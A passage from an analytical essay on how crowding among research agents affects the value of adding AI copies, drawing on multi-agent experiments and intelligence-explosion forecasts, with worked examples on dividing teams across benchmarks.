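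The agents appear to crowd each other rather than help each other when the comparison includes only agents whose records have just been erased. With 30 proposals per agent, one agent gained 4.5 percent, four separate agents gained 7.0 percent, and four that could see each other's programs gained 9.2 percent. Four times the effort produced about 1.6 times the gain without sharing and twice the gain with it, which puts λ at roughly 0.3 and 0.5. There were only three runs of each kind, their results varied widely, and the groups started from different scores.

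### Do agents run out of different ideas?

Agents are likely to duplicate each other's work more if they all favour the same few ideas. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of improving one training script: a single agent, three parallel agents with a coordinator that tried to merge their successful changes, and a team of three specialists who took turns editing one version. Each training run lasted five or ten minutes.

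The single agent made some early progress and then stalled. With five-minute runs, the parallel agents found seven improvements in 50 rounds and the specialists found three. The parallel agents could test up to four versions per round, while the specialists normally tested one, so the specialists may have found more improvements per test. The parallel agents kept shrinking the same part of the network. The specialists combined several changes at once, but their code broke more often.

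He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, followed single agents for 500 iterations on four language-model tasks. They grouped the agents' edits by purpose, such as adjusting the learning rate. The number of active groups fell by 50 to 70 percent, although the wording of the code changes stayed just as varied. Making the model's choices more random did little to prevent this. Each agent was repeating its own ideas. Several copies would presumably converge on the same few kinds of edit, but He and colleagues did not test that.

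They did test a remedy that favours neglected kinds of edit, rejects near-repeats and periodically checks progress on separate data. In runs of 300 iterations, it reduced the decline in active groups from 68 to 21 percent. The agents' scores on the measure they were optimising did not rise, but the share of the gain that carried over to tests the system never used rose from 41 to 74 percent. Encouraging variety without the periodic check raised that share to 67 percent. If repetition mainly makes gains less general, the harm will not be visible in a record of top scores.

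Other evidence suggests that variety doesn't matter much. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran six kinds of research agent three times on each of 18 machine-learning tasks, for 324 runs of 100 steps each. An agent's final result had almost no correlation with the number of distinct kinds of solution it tried (0.01) or the number of tokens it used (−0.005). Runs that concentrated on a few directions did slightly better. An agent that kept any change that helped and discarded the rest did nearly as well as the best agent, which was also the most elaborate.

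This is a good reason not to treat diversity as valuable in itself, but it is weak evidence about λ. Every agent worked alone, and because the number of steps was fixed, using more tokens mostly meant more reasoning per step. The correlations also pool tasks with very different typical gains, which could hide a relation within each task. Variety did seem to matter where improvements were rare. In a comparison of seven agents, the simple agent came first on tasks where small changes often helped, but sixth on the others. Of the seven, a new agent designed to search more widely once progress stalled had the best average result overall.

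Copies of one AI model don't always analyse a question the same way, either. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent ran the analysis 20 times. Claude Code tested an average of 53 statistical models per run and Codex 18, compared with 16 for a random sample of the human teams. None of the agents' statistical models exactly matched a human team's, but their estimates were mostly similar to the human teams'.

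Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agents matched or exceeded the human teams' methodological diversity. But Codex used the same basic regression method in 95 percent of its runs, and testing many models within a run doesn't guarantee that different runs try different approaches. The agents also had no score to beat, so nothing drew them towards the same obvious improvement, as the missing features of libexpat did.

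### From copies of a model to human researchers

In most of these experiments, the agents all ran on one model, often with the same instructions and starting code. People differ in training, experience and taste, so they should be less likely to pick the same next step. Using models from several companies might reduce the overlap among agents, but perhaps not by much, since Kim and colleagues found that accurate models from different companies tend to make similar errors.

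Human researchers compete for credit, hide their plans from rivals and leave failures unpublished, so they crowd each other in ways that these agents do not. In most of these systems, the software can show every agent what has failed. An Advisor can also give each of 15 workers a different experiment, whereas nobody has that authority over independent laboratories.

These runs also lasted only hours or days, too short a time for new people to learn a field or for a new benchmark to draw some researchers away. At best, the λ estimated from them corresponds to a sudden rise in the number of researchers, and Bloom and colleagues expect λ to be lower for a sudden rise than for gradual growth.

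## What does crowding imply for forecasts and for dividing research effort?

Many forecasts of AI progress involve a sudden rise in research effort, because a company whose AI could do research could run many copies of it at once. The immediate effect depends on λ, the exponent on research effort. With 100 times as many researchers, progress would be 2.5 times as fast if λ were 0.2, 10 times as fast if it were 0.5 and 25 times as fast if it were 0.7. The few reasonably precise estimates of λ lie in the lower half of that range, but none comes from research on today's language models.

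### When AI does the research

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that A measures how efficiently its software runs. Doubling A doubles the number of copies that the chips can support, so research effort is proportional to A. Putting A in place of R in the knowledge production function gives:

growth of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if r, the ratio λ/β, is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

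Crowding also affects how quickly the pace changes. Each doubling of A multiplies the time needed for the next doubling by:

2^(β−λ) = 2^(λ(1/r − 1))

*GATE* sets λ to 0.4 and β to 0.32 by default, so each doubling takes 95 percent as long as the last. If λ were 1 and β were 0.8, r would still be 1.25, but each doubling would take 87 percent as long as the last. Crowding therefore makes the acceleration more gradual without preventing it.

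With r above 1, the equation implies that A becomes infinite in finite time. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this result depends heavily on the equation's form. If the absolute gain in A were proportional to A × log A, for example, A would grow faster than exponentially but stay finite at every date. Ord also points out that each round of improvement takes time. If a round must take at least a week, say, only a limited number fit into a year, and A can't become infinite however large each improvement is. The equation leaves out this delay, and extra copies may do little to shorten it.

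### Counting crowding once

When r is estimated by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort, the result is λ/β, which already includes crowding. A forecaster who reduced this r because they expected AI copies to crowd each other would count crowding twice.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates r this way and gets 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Multiplying 1.07 by a λ of 0.6 would count crowding twice and give 0.64, turning a borderline case into a clear prediction that progress will slow.

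The paper's model has a second condition for acceleration, which is that AI must take over the remaining human research tasks fast enough. Both conditions held in 49 percent of its simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs combined.

One good reason to make a further allowance for crowding is that a measured r reflects only the crowding among past researchers. If λ falls as a field expands, an r based on thousands of people will be too high for millions of AI copies. But the right correction depends on how far λ falls, which nobody has measured at such a scale.

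### How forecasts treat λ

The illustrative growth curves in Forethought's March 2025 report on automated AI research omit crowding, according to a note on the graph. The curves start with software capacity doubling in one month. The second doubling takes 41 days if r is 0.7 and 19 days if r is 3.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) account for crowding in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* by setting λ at 0.6, though they acknowledge that they know of no good evidence for its value. They multiply λ by 0.5, the share of software progress they attribute to thinking rather than to computing power for experiments, to get an exponent of 0.3. For a given r, a lower exponent moderates both slowdowns and accelerations. With an exponent of 0.3, the second doubling in Forethought's examples would take about 33 days instead of 41 when progress slows, and 26 days instead of 19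 when it accelerates.

Crowding matters more for the first jump. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They apply the crowding penalty only to the number of copies, since one researcher who thinks faster doesn't duplicate anyone's work:

- The extra copies speed up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8.
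- The faster thinking speeds it up by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5.

Together these make progress about 15 times as fast. Without crowding, it would be 30 times as fast, and with λ at 0.2, about 8 times. Davidson and Houlden also consulted surveys of AI researchers and other forecasts, and settled on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8. They estimated about a 60 percent chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20 percent chance of at least ten years.

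Their simulations draw r and the exponent of 0.3 from separate distributions. When the exponent is high, β must also be high to keep r consistent with the evidence. This avoids deducting the effect of crowding twice.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes the same precaution for technology as a whole, pairing its λ of 0.75 with the lower of Bloom and colleagues' two estimates of β. It then calculates how much research effort would produce a century's worth of progress in a decade. Effort must first rise by a factor of 10^(1/λ) to make progress ten times as fast, then grow by 40 percent a year to maintain that pace as ideas get harder to find. The table shows the results for other values of λ, keeping r the same.

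| λ | Initial rise in effort | Total rise over the decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10-fold | 290-fold |
| 0.75 | 22-fold | 620-fold |
| 0.5 | 100-fold | 2,900-fold |
| 0.2 | 100,000-fold | 2.9 million-fold |

In the paper's conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold every year once AI matches human researchers, or about 10 million-fold in a decade. The paper calculates that this would produce more than 300 years' worth of progress if λ is 0.75. With λ at 0.2 and the same r, the equation gives only about 60 years' worth. The paper suggests λ may be closer to 1 for AI, because some of the apparent crowding among human researchers comes from adding less able recruits, and copies of a model don't become less able as their number grows.

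Newer work has focused on how strongly gains in AI ability feed back into research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for progress to accelerate without more people or computing power. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9 percent since coding agents launched, though they think this effect has been growing.

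*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback between fields of research, and feedback from economic growth, which pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns, so an r below 1 for software alone wouldn't rule out explosive growth. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of other sectors led to infinite growth within six years.

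### Scarce computing power

Sceptics object that a company with far more researchers would still have the same computers for experiments. Most estimates of r come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have required more computers.

Suppose that people and computing power contribute equally to research effort and have grown at the same rate. Suppose also that dividing the growth of technology by the growth in staff gives an r of 1.4. If computing power stopped growing, r would fall to 0.7, and progress would slow instead of accelerating. This correction is legitimate, unlike a second deduction for crowding, because an input that grew in the past would no longer be growing. Forethought lowers its best guess for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 for this reason.

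If thinking could not make up for missing experiments, the shortage would matter even more, and extra researchers would eventually add almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well thinking can replace experiments was inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves computing power for experiments out of its model, so its figure of 49 percent does not account for this objection.

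Forethought replies that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, and that AI could design those experiments more carefully. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

Davidson and Houlden also cite interviews in which AI researchers guessed that having a tenth of the computing power would slow them down by 40 percent, which implies a weight for computing power of only about 0.22. But the researchers were imagining a tenfold cut to their own resources. Replacing each of them with 900 researchers' worth of AI labour would leave far less computing power for each researcher's worth of labour, and the same weight might not apply.

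### Average and marginal returns

Crowding also affects which problems people should work on. One more person on a problem adds only λ times the average output per person. If λ is 0.5, a newcomer who receives an average share of the credit is credited with twice the output they add.

Suppose 200 teams can choose between two benchmarks, and progress on each is equally valuable. On the popular benchmark, R teams produce 10√R units of progress a year. On the new one, each team produces one unit, however many join. If each team's credit equals the average output on its benchmark, teams will join the popular benchmark until its average falls to one unit, at 100 teams. The last team to join adds half a unit there but would have added a whole unit on the new benchmark. The best division puts 25 teams on the popular benchmark, because another team would then add one unit on either.

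| | Teams on popular benchmark | Teams on new benchmark | Total progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams choose freely | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Best division | 25 | 175 | 225 |

When teams choose freely, they make no more progress in total than they would if the popular benchmark didn't exist.

The problem arises because the benchmarks have different values of λ. If λ is 0.5 on both, and 100 teams choose between a benchmark that yields 10√R and one that yields 5√R, they will split 80 to 20, which makes average output per team equal. One more team would add half the average on either benchmark, so its contribution is also equal, and no other division would produce more. Papers can therefore be heavily concentrated on a few datasets, as Koch and colleagues found, without any misallocation. If progress on the more productive benchmark earned twice as much credit, the split would shift to 94 to 6, but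 total progress would fall by only about 2 percent.

Effort can also be spread over time. A^β rises each year in proportion to R^λ, so if λ is 0.5, a group of 25 working for four years raises it by twice as much as a group of 100 working for one year. Both use 100 researcher-years, but the smaller group's results take longer to arrive.

### Reducing the crowd

One remedy is to give less credit for progress on crowded benchmarks. In the first example, halving the credit on the popular benchmark would leave 25 teams there, which is the best number. Conferences could move toward this by asking for more than a new record on a crowded benchmark. But the right discount depends on λ, which nobody knows accurately for any single benchmark.

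Publishing failures is worthwhile if it saves more time than it takes. Suppose that a report on a failed idea takes a week to write and that 100 people each spend an hour reading it. Together, they spend about three and a half working weeks on the report. If testing the idea takes a month, the report saves time overall by stopping just one other team from repeating the work. It is likely to do so on a popular benchmark, but much less likely on one that few people use.

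Assigning research directions would prevent duplication more directly. In the earlier example of 100 equally attractive ideas, 100 researchers choosing blindly would try about 63 of them, while a coordinator could assign each researcher a different idea so that all 100 were tried, 58 percent more. The gain is smaller if good ideas sometimes fail because of programming errors. If each attempt had only a 50 percent chance of revealing whether an idea works, researchers would find out about 50 ideas with coordination and about 39 without it. That gain is only 27 percent because some of the duplicated attempts would have been useful second tries. Coordinators have helped teams of AI agents, but rival laboratories have reasons to hide their plans. A coordinator could also steer everyone away from an unfashionable idea that turns out to be right.

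New benchmarks let researchers spread out. If λ is 0.5, splitting 100 researchers equally between two equally productive benchmarks raises their combined output by 41 percent. But the split also loses some benefits of a shared benchmark. For example, both groups may discover the same methods, or nobody may be able to tell whose method is better. If these losses reduce the value of the combined output by more than 29 percent, the split isn't worthwhile. If λ is 0.7, the limit is 19 percent. Researchers lose least by moving when the old benchmark is saturated.
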